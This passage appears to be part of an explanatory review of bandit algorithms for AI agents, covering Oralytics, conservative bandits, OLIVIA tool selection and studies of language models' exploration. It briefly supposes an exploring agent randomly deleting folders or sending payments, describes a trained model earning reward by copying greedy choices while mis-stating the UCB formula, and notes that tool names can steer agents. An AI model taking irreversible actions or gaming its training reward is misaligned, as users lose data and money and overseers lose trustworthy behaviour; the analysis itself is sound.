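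*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports some failures that the backups did not prevent. The recorded failures came from software faults rather than exploration. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learning algorithm was working, but another program did not wait long enough for the algorithm's schedules and sent blank ones to some phones. In MiWaves, a similar trial on reducing cannabis use, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's records were not updated, and one person got the decision meant for another. Both teams also checked for unreasonable numbers of prompts and for probabilities outside the limits, and found neither.

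### Whether the algorithm learned

An algorithm that chooses at random can appear to learn just by chance. Trella and colleagues tested for this in 16 contexts, made by combining two values of each of the four facts. For each context, they reran the trial 500 times in a simulator where prompts had no effect in that context, and compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial. They highlight three of the contexts.

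| Context | Estimate in the trial | Comparison with simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, recent score of 28 seconds, prompts at 20% of decisions, app not opened | Prompts work | Unlikely to be chance |
| Morning, recent score of 100 seconds, prompts at 45% of decisions, app opened | Prompts do not work | Unlikely to be chance |
| Morning, recent score of 28 seconds, prompts at 45% of decisions, app not opened | Prompts work | Probably chance |

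In the third context, the estimated benefit rose during the trial, and a team that looked only at that graph would have reported a success. The second context is better evidence of learning, because the data overturned the designers' starting assumption, based on the pilot, that a prompt added 53 seconds for someone who had opened the app the day before. But Trella and colleagues judged the results from plots, and with 16 contexts, one or two could stand out by luck.

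These results also don't show how much the app improved anyone's brushing, because all participants had it and the trial had no control group. A randomised trial with 230 people was due to start in January 2026 and end in September 2027, according to a copy of its registry entry, Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. One of its two groups will get digital coaching, which includes feedback, lessons and small incentives as well as the algorithm's prompts, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*. Even a clear benefit would therefore not show whether the algorithm did better than prompts at random times.

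### When an error cannot be undone

The Oralytics team could let the algorithm explore because its worst mistake was to send an unnecessary reminder or omit a needed one. The theory of regret also assumes that a single mistake does limited harm. Each reward usually lies between 0 and 1, so one mistake adds at most 1 to the total loss, and later rounds can make up for it. An algorithm can therefore make any particular mistake and still have low regret, as long as it doesn't make that mistake too often.

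A news site can look for better headlines with little loss by showing a random one 1% of the time. If the best headline gets clicks from 5% of readers and a random one from 4%, then over a million views the site shows 10,000 random headlines and loses about 100 clicks out of 50,000, or 0.2%.

Suppose an office agent makes 50 decisions a day and also explores 1% of the time. It has ten actions, including one that permanently deletes a folder and another that sends a payment. At each decision, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting a folder at random. Over two weeks, it has about a 50% chance of randomly deleting at least one folder, and about a 75% chance of randomly deleting a folder or sending a payment. If rewards range from 0 to 1, this exploration can reduce the expected reward by at most 0.01 per decision, so the regret looks as harmless as the news site's.

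Exploring less does not solve the problem. To keep the chance of a random deletion below 1% a year, the agent could take only about one random action every ten years, and it would learn almost nothing from that.

More sophisticated exploration does not reliably help either. LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, which favours deleting a folder if the agent has never done so. Thompson sampling would avoid deletion if it started with a strong prior that deletion is bad, but an engineer would have to supply such a prior for every dangerous action.

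### Conservative bandits

Some researchers have built limits on losses into the algorithm. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) introduced algorithms for a company that wants to explore while maintaining its revenue. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to choices with a context, with the company's existing strategy as the baseline. In every round t, the algorithm must satisfy

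total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward the baseline would have earned

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to risk. Suppose the baseline always earns 1, an untried action might earn 0, and α is 0.1. After nine rounds with the baseline action, the algorithm has earned 9. It may then explore in the tenth, because even a reward of 0 would leave it with 9, exactly 90% of the baseline's 10. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as building up a budget that the algorithm can spend on exploration. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) points out a drawback of one such algorithm: it often plays the baseline for a very long time before it explores at all.

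This guarantee suits a company that worries about a bad quarter, but it does not protect a folder from deletion. If the agent records a deletion as a reward of 0, the deletion counts the same as a useless web search, and the constraint permits one every ten rounds. An engineer could record it as −1,000. The constraint would then forbid the deletion at first but allow it after 10,009 rounds of ordinary work, about 200 days for the office agent, because the permitted loss grows as the agent works without an accident.

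Stricter versions solve only part of the problem. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the algorithm actually receives as well as expected ones, but still adds them up over time. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's, so no budget can accumulate. That would rule out an action known to be disastrous, but would still allow one that normally earns 1.2 and loses 1,000 once in 10,000 uses, because its expected reward is about 1.1.

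### Keeping dangerous actions away from the algorithm

The simplest protection is to remove dangerous actions from the options the algorithm can choose. Oralytics could only send a prompt or do nothing, so no estimate, however wrong, could have made it change a patient's treatment. An office agent could likewise move files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. The company would have to pay for the extra storage and need another procedure for data that it must delete at once. Removing an action also prevents the system from learning whether that action would have been useful.

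A list of actions only works if each action has limited consequences. "Send a reminder" does, but "run a command" could mean almost anything, including deleting every file the agent can reach.

Human approval keeps such actions available, but a careful reviewer will refuse many exploratory actions because, by definition, they do not look best. The agent will then mostly collect data on choices that people already favour. The log also becomes harder to use, because the probability that an action goes ahead now depends on the reviewer as well as the algorithm, and the reviewer's probability of approving it is unknown. At 30 seconds each, 100 approvals a day take 50 minutes, and a reviewer who has approved the first 90 may not read the last ten closely.

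An agent can make mistakes in a simulator without harming anyone, and for some purposes simulation is enough. Before any cardiac patient had received a suggestion from standard reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues found in simulation that it did no better than chance. But building a simulator takes data and work, and its results depend on the designers' assumptions, as the Oralytics team's tests of their penalty show. An agent that handles files can practise on a copy of the disk, but payments are harder to simulate because the designers have to guess what a supplier will do with money sent by mistake.

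## OLIVIA, a bandit that picks an agent's tools

OLIVIA, a system by Yu and colleagues, uses LinUCB to pick an agent's next tool. It treats every call as a separate bandit round, although each result the agent reads can change what it should do next. An agent with tools may also have dozens of actions, whereas Oralytics had two, and one Oralytics prompt changed the next decision only slightly. On four benchmarks, OLIVIA beat an agent that does not learn, but it used a reward that a deployed agent would not receive.

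### Thought, action and observation

OLIVIA builds on a common agent design called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result, called an observation. It then repeats these steps with all three added to its text. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three actions on Wikipedia: open the start of an article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. The office agent might write that it needs the supplier's contract, look it up in the database, read that the contract allows a yearly increase, and then decide whether it still needs the web. A thought only adds to the model's own text, which the model reads before choosing the next action.

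The model learned the pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt. On Fever, a fact-checking benchmark, it was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.9% when it acted without writing thoughts and 56.3% when it reasoned without searching. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from at least two passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, lower than the 29.4% for reasoning without searching. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA and found that the model reasoned badly in 47% of them, sometimes repeating the same thoughts and actions, and that its searches found nothing useful in 23%. An agent like this can repeat a mistake on the next question because its weights and prompt haven't changed.

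The thoughts may also contribute less to ReAct's performance than its name suggests. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on household tasks in a text-based simulator to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task.

### How OLIVIA chooses and learns

Just before a language model writes its next token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, which summarises the text so far. To score each possible token, the model multiplies this list by a fixed set of weights for that token. Tokens with higher scores are more likely. If the model can output only tool names, it is already giving each tool a linear score. Yu and colleagues replace these fixed weights with learnable ones, one set per tool, and leave the rest of the model frozen.

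1. The model reads the task and the history, writes a thought, and produces the hidden state u, which serves as the context.
2. OLIVIA multiplies u by each tool's weights to estimate that tool's reward.
3. It adds LinUCB's bonus for uncertainty and calls the tool with the highest total.
4. It receives a reward of 1 or 0 and updates the weights of that tool alone.

After a fixed number of calls, a tool is no longer an option for that task, which limits the kind of repetition that Yao and colleagues saw.

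Yahoo started each new article's weights at zero, but OLIVIA starts each tool's weights at the embedding of its name, which is the average of the vectors the language model uses for the name's tokens. A tool called "weather forecast" should therefore begin with a higher score on a question about rain than on one about contracts. The starting weights matter because few tools will ever get enough trials to learn all their weights from zero. Each tool needs one weight for every number in the model's hidden state, and Qwen3-4B, one of the two models tested, has 2,560, six times as many as OrcaRouter's context.

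In a familiar context, though, the name soon stops mattering. If a tool's starting score in context u is s₀ and n is the sum of the squares of the numbers in u, then after one trial with reward r the estimate for the same context is

(s₀ + r·n) / (1 + n)

With s₀ = 0.6 and n = 9, one failure lowers the estimate to 0.06 and one success raises it to 0.96. Either outcome reduces the uncertainty from 3 to 0.95. The trial has little effect in a very different context, where the tool's name still largely determines its score.

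### Results on four benchmarks

Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, on ToolBench, TaskBench, its multimedia version TaskBench-MM, and BFCL. Each task has a set of candidate tools and a reference solution that lists the right ones. The team ran each method through the tasks three times in random order and measured F1, which combines the share of the agent's calls that were right with the share of the right tools that it called. F1 is 1 only if both shares are 100%.

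OLIVIA's main rival was CLIN (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023), an agent that also keeps its language model frozen. After each attempt, the model rewrites a list of lessons that the agent consults on later attempts, for example that opening a door may be necessary to move between rooms. The model writes "may" for uncertain lessons and "should" for firmer ones.

| Method | ToolBench | TaskBench | TaskBench-MM | BFCL |
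|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen | 0.520 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.272 |
| CLIN, Qwen | 0.553 | **0.211** | 0.170 | 0.307 |
| OLIVIA, Qwen | **0.585** | 0.205 | **0.178** | **0.366** |
| ReAct, Mistral | 0.386 | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.281 |
| CLIN, Mistral | 0.394 | 0.193 | 0.127 | 0.324 |
| OLIVIA, Mistral | **0.420** | **0.208** | **0.207** | **0.352** |
| Bandit alone | 0.348 | 0.155 | 0.126 | 0.242 |

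On average, OLIVIA scored 0.05 higher than ReAct and 0.03 higher than CLIN. On TaskBench with Qwen, however, CLIN scored 0.211 and OLIVIA 0.205, although Yu and colleagues write that OLIVIA ended above CLIN on all four benchmarks. With three runs, that 0.006 gap could easily be noise. CLIN rewrote its notes only after each task, whereas OLIVIA updated after every call, so some of OLIVIA's advantage may come from more frequent feedback rather than from the bandit.

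The bandit alone did worse than ReAct on every benchmark with both Qwen and Mistral. Yu and colleagues don't explain how the bandit alone worked, but its scores are identical for both models, so it presumably used neither. On ToolBench, it did about as well as BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, which scored 0.353. Most of OLIVIA's performance therefore comes from how the language model processes the request. On ToolBench with Qwen, the model scored 0.520 without feedback, and learning from feedback added 0.065.

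One example suggests that OLIVIA may learn something cruder than which tool suits which request. A user wants a short web link for a team event, which requires three link tools. When this task came third in the stream, OLIVIA made six calls, all wrong and nearly all to film and streaming services. The model had just written that the user needed a short link, so the tools' names were not enough to guide the choice. When the same task came up again as number 935, OLIVIA called three streaming tools and then all three link tools. It called the last two link tools after the model had written that every task was complete.

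Yu and colleagues credit the exploration bonus for the eventual success. OLIVIA may instead have learned which tools were often right across the whole stream and tried those first. A single example cannot show which explanation is right, but it could be tested on tasks that never repeat and that need every tool equally often.

### A reward after every call

In a separate test on synthetic data, Yu and colleagues compared a reward after every step with a single reward at the end. F1 was 0.536 with step rewards and 0.323 with only the final reward. OLIVIA picked the best action 98% of the time with step rewards and 36% of the time without them. Adding the final reward to the step rewards left F1 at 0.536.

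The gap shows how much a learner loses when it has to work out which of several calls led to the reward. But the data came from a linear reward function, exactly as LinUCB assumes, and each step's immediate reward reliably indicated its value. Switching a real agent to step rewards brings this benefit only if someone can judge each step correctly when it happens.

### What the answer key supplied

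On the benchmarks, OLIVIA's rewards were based on the list of tools in each task's reference solution. A call earned 1 if its tool was on the list and earlier calls had not already matched every entry for that tool, and 0 otherwise. A live agent has no such list, and if it had one, it would not need to learn which tool to call. An engineer would have to use a proxy reward, such as whether the tool returned any text, another model's rating, or the user's reaction at the end. Thumbtack's experience shows that a proxy can rank worse options above better ones.

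The key also helped OLIVIA in the middle of a task. After a wrong call, OLIVIA immediately lowers its estimate for that tool and is less likely to repeat the mistake. The ReAct agent got no such correction. The key also set the step limit for every method, which was the number of tools in the reference solution plus a small allowance. In the ToolBench examples, a task with three right tools got six steps and one with nine got twelve. An agent that finds all three tools in six calls has an F1 of 0.67. If it had a fixed limit of twelve calls and used them all, its F1 would be 0.40. Every method had the same limit, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect, but a live agent has to decide for itself when to stop.

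OLIVIA's reward also ignores the order in which an agent uses its tools. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) built its tasks from maps of which tools depend on which. About five in six of the structures it sampled link several tools, in a chain or a branching graph. Its multimedia tools include a file downloader and a video editor, and OLIVIA's reward would give full marks to an agent that edits a video before downloading it.

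The tests may not have included tool results. Yu and colleagues describe a history that contains observations, but in their pseudocode each thought depends only on the task, earlier thoughts and earlier tool choices. Their examples also show no tool results. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they tested whether an agent can name the right set of tools, which is easier than reacting to what the tools return.

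Sometimes the user does know which option was right. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) uses LinUCB for a personal assistant that has several apps for the same job. Someone who asks for a cappuccino may have six coffee apps and prefer one. LinUCB learns that preference, and the language model overrides it only if the request names another app. As with a router, each request needs only one choice. Gan and colleagues simulated the users, though, and drew the right app for each ordinary request from a hidden set of preferences.

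### When the best first call loses

Even a perfect reward for each call would leave a problem, because a bandit ignores how one call changes the options for the next.

Suppose the office agent can make two calls to find out why a supplier raised its prices, and receives a reward of 1 for each call that returns something usable. It can start with a web search, which often finds a relevant article. Or it can look up the supplier's record, which seldom explains the increase but contains the contract number the agent can use to open the contract.

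| First call | Expected reward | Best second call | Expected reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.6 | Another web search | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Supplier record | 0.3 | Open the contract | 0.9 | 1.2 |

LinUCB learns that the search has an expected reward of 0.6 and the record 0.3, so it starts with the search. Both estimates are correct, so more data will only make them more certain. Over 1,000 such questions, LinUCB gets 200 fewer usable results than an agent that starts with the record.

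LinUCB's regret doesn't include this loss, because regret compares the chosen tool with the best one only in the contexts that the agent's earlier calls produced. In the first context, the search is the best tool, so the regret is zero. In the second, the agent has no contract number, so another search is the best it can do and the regret is zero again. The agent never reaches the context in which it could have opened the contract, so it can have zero regret while losing a sixth of the reward on every question.

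Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different measure, policy regret, which compares the agent's reward with what another sequence of actions would have earned from the start. In the example, policy regret is 200. In their more extreme case, a bad first action reduces the agent's reward by 1 in every later round, whatever it does next. The agent's ordinary regret is zero because all the later actions are equally bad, but its policy regret grows every round.

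This problem doesn't show up in OLIVIA's benchmarks. A reference solution that opens the contract would also include looking up the supplier record, so the lookup would earn a reward of 1 immediately. Whoever wrote the solution has already worked out which early steps help later, so choosing the step with the highest immediate reward is also the right choice in the long run.

Without a key, the office agent's engineers could add a bonus to the reward for looking up the record, much as Oralytics subtracted a penalty for prompts. The correct bonus is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which raises the reward for the lookup to 0.8, above the 0.6 for searching. But the engineers would have to know the bonus or estimate it with full reinforcement learning. They could also train the language model's weights on whole runs instead.

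### Choosing a whole strategy

A bandit can also avoid the problem by choosing less often. Arora and colleagues proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee slowly growing policy regret if an action's effects may last forever. If the effects end after a known number of rounds, an algorithm can repeat one action for a longer block of rounds and learn from the block's average reward. A tool call's effects mostly end with the task, so each task is a natural block. Russo and colleagues describe the equivalent for reinforcement learning, where a single bandit action is a policy for a whole episode. For the office agent, the actions would be "search twice" and "find the record, then open the contract". A bandit that receives each plan's total reward would learn that the first earns 1.0 and the second 1.2.

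*Optimizing Life Sciences Agents in Real-Time using Reinforcement Learning* (Chadderwala, 2025) applies a bandit in this way to an agent that answers questions on biology and medicine. For each question, Thompson sampling makes one choice before the agent starts. Chadderwala tested three versions. The first chose between a direct answer and step-by-step reasoning, the second chose a tool, such as a drug database or a medical literature search, and the third chose among five specialists, each with its own instructions. The context is five numbers: the question's length and counts of words that suggest complexity, drugs, proteins or clinical matters. The reward comes after the complete answer, so it reflects every step that followed from the choice.

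| Choice | Bandit, thumbs up | Random choice, thumbs up |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 23 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Tool | 24 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Specialist | 22 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The reward was 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. Chadderwala does not say whether experts, ordinary users or the developer gave the ratings. Across the three versions, the bandit got 69 approvals out of 90 and random choice got 44, a difference unlikely to be luck if the ratings were independent. But random choice is a weak baseline. Chadderwala planned to compare the bandit with an agent that always uses the same strategy, but reports no scores for that agent. Always reasoning step by step might have done nearly as well as the bandit. The bandit's success rate fell from 76.7% to 58.3% without the five context numbers, which is better evidence that matching the choice to the question helped.

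Choosing once per question does not make the reward more accurate. One test question is about when warfarin, a blood thinner, should not be combined with a common class of painkillers, and few users can check the answer. Chadderwala warns that a system trained on user satisfaction may reinforce misconceptions.

A bandit that chooses whole plans also needs a list of plans to choose from, because 30 tools and five steps allow more than 24 million sequences, far too many to try. *CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a pool of workflows, which are short programs that combine model calls and tools. A bandit then learns which workflow suits which question. For the MATH benchmark, the pool had 68 workflows, and the system solved 53.9% of the test problems, compared with 46.3% for the same language model without a workflow. The reward came from training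 questions with known answers, and in its standard mode the system stops exploring once training ends. It therefore needs no live reward, but it has the same drawback as freezing a router.

A version of the system that used LinUCB settled on one workflow for every question, and scored 1.6 points lower on average over two benchmarks. Sun and colleagues attribute this to LinUCB's difficulty with relationships between the numbers in the context, and a line of algebra shows how that can happen. They describe each pairing by placing the question's numbers q and the workflow's numbers w in one long list. A linear estimate of the reward is then

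θ₁′q + θ₂′w

The first term is the same for every workflow, so the workflow with the largest second term has the highest estimate for every question. OLIVIA avoids this problem by keeping a separate set of weights for each tool.

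## Whether language models can explore on their own

OLIVIA attaches a bandit to a language model whose weights never change. A model can also learn from its prompt. An engineer could leave out the bandit, paste in the results of every earlier call, and ask the model to choose the next tool, but this works only if the model explores.

### GPT-4 and five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem without context. In the main version, one of five buttons paid out with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The model usually had 100 presses, and before each one it received the problem description and the results so far.

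The team varied five features of the prompt, with two versions of each, which gave 32 designs. The scenario involved either buttons or advertisements. The prompt either included a hint to explore or did not. It contained either a list of every past choice or only the number of times each option had been chosen and its average reward. The model had to give either one option or a probability for each. It was either allowed to reason first or told to give only the answer.

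Most designs failed the way a greedy algorithm does, because the model stopped pressing the best button early and never went back to it. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of 20 runs, each lasting 500 rounds.

The only combination that explored adequately was GPT-4 with the button story, the hint, the averages and step-by-step reasoning. In about one of its 40 runs, each 200 rounds long, it never pressed the best button in the second half. When the full list of presses replaced the averages, this happened in about five runs. Asking GPT-4 for probabilities also kept it from committing early, but it then kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had learned.

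A short trial can hide a failure to explore. Over 100 rounds, the median run with the plainest prompt earned more than the median run with the successful prompt, because about half of the plainest prompt's runs happened to settle on the best button. The successful prompt's advantage in reward became clear only in the 500-round test.

The averages are also harder to supply when there is a context. For five buttons, five averages and five counts are enough. But the office agent seldom gets the same question twice, so an average for each tool on each question would be based on only one or two calls. LinUCB solves this by combining evidence from similar questions, and an engineer who builds that kind of summary for the prompt has already written most of a bandit algorithm.

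### Whether newer models still settle too early

Many language models still fail to explore on their own, although the failure is no longer universal. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) again found that models often settled on a poor action unless the prompt told them to explore. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, analyzed 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that poor exploration contributed to 38 of them, typically because the model accepted a mediocre strategy without testing others.

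Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, asked language models to delegate 50 arithmetic questions, each to one of two simulated helpers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt included each helper's record and a warning that a helper with few attempts might deserve another try. Even so, GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B tended to give nearly all the questions to one helper, often the worse one.

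This test shows a habit more than a serious mistake, because sending all 50 questions to the worse helper loses only about five correct answers. Even splitting the questions equally would leave a standard error of about 0.14 on a difference of 0.10, so the test is too short to identify the better helper reliably. Qwen's behaviour was harder to justify because it often stayed with a helper that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models.

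Choi and colleagues also let four models consult one another on graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 cases. After the learning phase, the four models' average accuracy was 58% when LinUCB chose whom each model consulted and 46% when the models chose for themselves. Exploring mattered less in a group of four stronger models, where every option was good. The two methods had similar regret in that group, and accuracy was 77% with LinUCB and 72% without it.

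In other tests, the names of the actions influenced the models more than the rewards did. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) used three actions that always gave 75, 50 and 25 points, so one try of each was enough to find the best. They changed only the labels. The table shows regret in a clothing recommendation task, where 0 means always choosing the best action and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that ignores labels, had a regret of 0.15.

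| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| "Highest" on the best action, "Lowest" on the worst | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| The same two labels swapped | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Clothes that seem to suit the user pay least | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

With meaningless labels, Qwen and Gemini explored about as well as UCB1. With accurate labels, Qwen and OLMo beat UCB1 because they hardly needed to explore. OLMo chose the worst action every time when the labels were misleading. Each figure averages only ten runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. Adding a warning to the prompt that labels might mislead usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading and increased it when they were not, so an engineer has to know in advance whether the labels are misleading.

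This bias is usually useful because tool names tend to be informative, but it also gives whoever names the tools some control over the agent. A supplier that named its tool "best_search" might get more calls without returning better results.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview date from 2025, and newer models may explore better. An agent that can run code could also calculate a bandit algorithm's scores itself, if it recognised that the task needed one.

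### Knowing the formula and following it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 models on problems with ten actions and 50 rounds. The versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried about 65% of the actions, and the one with 2 billion tried 40%. The models mostly stopped trying new actions after about ten rounds.

The team then asked the largest model to write out an upper confidence bound algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the highest-scoring action 87% of the time. But in those cases it took that action only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the actions it had already tried.

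Choi and colleagues found a different weakness in Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the model two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and measured how often it still favoured the worse one in the last ten rounds.

| Who calculates and who chooses | Runs ending on the worse helper | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50% | 20.0 |
| Model, with the formula in its prompt | 23% | 13.5 |
| Program calculates, model chooses | 0% | 9.9 |
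| Program calculates and chooses | 0% | 9.8 |

Qwen followed the scores when a program supplied them, whereas Gemma often did not use scores it had calculated correctly. These results do not contradict each other, because Gemma chose among ten actions and Qwen between two. In the Qwen experiment, the model contributed nothing once the program had the scores, so an engineer could have saved the cost of calling it.

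### Training a model to explore

Schmied and colleagues also trained the Gemma models on the rewards they earned. This raised the share of actions the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points and lowered its regret. Adding a reward for trying each new action raised the share from 50% to 70%. Making the model try every action once at the start helped most. The 27-billion-parameter model then nearly matched the bandit algorithm without any training on rewards, so its main weakness was in collecting evidence.

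Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using several methods. The most successful method gave the model a reward of 1 whenever it chose the same action as an upper confidence bound algorithm. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the best of five actions in 63% of 300 rounds. Training raised this to 86%, compared with 81% for the algorithm it imitated.

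The gain came with a risk. Before training, the model never abandoned the best action for good after round 50. Afterwards it did so in 7.8% of runs, compared with 3.1% for the algorithm. With 64 runs, that is five against two, so the comparison with the algorithm is weak, but the model's written reasoning reveals a cause. The algorithm adds this bonus to an action's average reward:

C √(ln t / N)

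Here t is the current round, N is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action, and C is a constant. The trained model usually wrote ln(N + 1) in place of ln t. For an action tried five times, with C = 0.5, the correct bonus grows from 0.44 in round 50 to 0.53 in round 300, so a neglected action is eventually tried again. The model's version stays at 0.30 until the action is tried again.

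Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the training reward. Late in a run, the algorithm mostly chooses the action with the highest average, so a model can earn most of the training reward by doing the same. A company that tested only the average result would have preferred the trained model and missed the runs in which that model gave up on the best action.

### How LLMP-UCB gets uncertainty from repeated answers

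A language model can also predict rewards and leave the choice to a bandit rule. In LLMP-UCB, which Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) introduce in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, a program asks the model several times, with the same prompt, what reward an action will bring. The model's sampling is partly random, so the answers vary. The program calculates their mean and standard deviation for each action and chooses the action with the highest

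score = mean + β × standard deviation

with β set to 1 in the experiments.

Suppose the model predicts 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for a web search and 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 for the database. The means are 0.60 and 0.50 and the standard deviations are 0.06 and 0.23. Adding each mean to its standard deviation gives scores of 0.66 and 0.73. The program calls the database, which scores higher because the model's predictions for it vary more.

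Disagreement among a model's answers is a weaker measure of uncertainty than LinUCB's bonus, which depends on how often the system has tried an action in similar contexts. The spread of a model's answers also depends on the sampling temperature, a randomness setting that Berdica and colleagues fixed at 0.6. At a temperature of 0, the answers would be practically identical and the bonus based on their spread would vanish. If the model were consistently wrong about a tool it had never tried, that tool would also get no bonus, even though exploring would help most in that case.

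Berdica and colleagues compared the methods on simulated film recommendations with six kinds of reward. The "joint" version of LLMP-UCB covers all the actions in one prompt. The figures are total regret, averaged over five runs.

| Reward depends on | LinUCB | Model chooses directly | LLMP-UCB | LLMP-UCB, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features extracted from text | 10.2 | 11.5 | 17.2 | **2.6** |
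| A language model's rating | 43.2 | 36.0 | 40.0 | **35.6** |
| Numbers, linear | **36.6** | 190.0 | 54.2 | 65.7 |
| Numbers, polynomial | 351.9 | **302.7** | 378.6 | 374.2 |
| Numbers, piecewise | 181.6 | 346.6 | **150.0** | **150.0** |
| Numbers, with sines and exponentials | **23.0** | 43.7 | 23.2 | 103.7 |

The first row has the only clear win for language models on text, and only the joint version achieved it. In the second row, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and a language model has a natural advantage at predicting another language model's ratings. Berdica and colleagues write that one of their two versions always at least matched the model that chooses directly, but on the polynomial reward both versions had higher regret than that model.

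They also tested the methods on sorting short texts, with a reward of 1 for choosing the right category. One dataset, Banking77, has bank customers' messages in 77 categories, some as similar as declined card payments and declined cash withdrawals. The numerical bandits received each text as an embedding, a list of numbers like the one OrcaRouter gets from a small language model. These bandits often matched or beat the methods that called Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5-7B for every decision. The joint version did badly with 77 categories.

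LLMP-UCB needs far more computation than LinUCB. With five predictions for each of Banking77's 77 categories, it would need 385 model calls to sort one message. LinUCB needs one embedding and 77 small calculations.

### The diagnostic

Berdica and colleagues turn these results into a two-step test for engineers. The first step is to ask whether predicting the reward takes judgement about the text that embedding similarity cannot provide. If so, they recommend a language model. If the reward depends only on numbers or structure, a numerical bandit is enough, even when the relationship is nonlinear.

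If the answer is unclear, the second step is to run LinUCB on embeddings of different lengths, from 2 numbers to 768. With short embeddings, LinUCB has few weights to learn, so its accuracy rises quickly but levels off early. Longer embeddings need more data but reach higher accuracy. If LinUCB's accuracy levels off near the language model's at a short or medium length, the language model is not worth its cost.

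For the office agent, questions about contract prices probably have similar embeddings and need the same tool, so LinUCB should do well. Telling whether a clause permits a price rise is harder, because "may increase" and "may not increase" can have similar embeddings even though they mean opposite things.

The first step is a rule of thumb, as Berdica and colleagues acknowledge, and its support for language models comes mainly from one row of the table. The second step requires knowing the language model's accuracy, so the company has to run that more expensive option on at least a sample. The test is still cheap compared with building an agent around a language model it may not need.

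### Prior knowledge and known probabilities

A language model's main advantage comes before there is any data. In the film experiment, a model with no record of past rewards had less than half the regret of random choice when the reward depended on text features. But prior knowledge can also make choices worse than random. On the polynomial reward, the model's regret was about 56% higher than that of random choice.

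The same knowledge should help when an engineer adds a tool. The model can use the tool's description to predict when it will be useful, while a standard LinUCB starts with no information about the new tool. This is plausible, but none of the bandit experiments above tested it by adding an action partway through.

An explicit algorithm's uncertainty is easier to check than a language model's, because an engineer can trace LinUCB's exploration bonus to particular past calls. Thompson sampling also provides the propensities needed for later evaluation, which LinUCB alone does not.

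Propensities are hard to get from a model that reasons before it chooses. Different lines of reasoning can lead to the same tool, so the tool's propensity is the total probability of all the texts that end in choosing it. An engineer could estimate it by repeating the request, but a tool that the model picks 1% of the time would appear only about once in 100 repeats. Asking the model to state probabilities and having a program draw from them gives exact propensities. In the 2024 experiments, this method chose the options about equally often, which is useful for evaluation but serves users poorly.

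*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) recommends combining the two, with the bandit handling uncertainty and the model interpreting text. One simple way to do this is epsilon-greedy, with the model's choice replacing the action with the highest estimate. With four tools and a random pick in 10% of cases, the model's choice has a propensity of 0.925 and each other tool has a propensity of 0.025. If the program logs both the model's choice and the tool actually called, these propensities are exact, however the model reached its decision. However, 7.5% of calls go to a tool the model did not choose, so every tool on the list must be safe to call at random.

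## Cursor's training on programmers' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates the weights of its language models several times a day based on how programmers react to the models' output, rather than adding a separate bandit on top. It first did this with Tab, a feature that makes one small choice at a time, and later with Composer, an agent that can take hundreds of steps.

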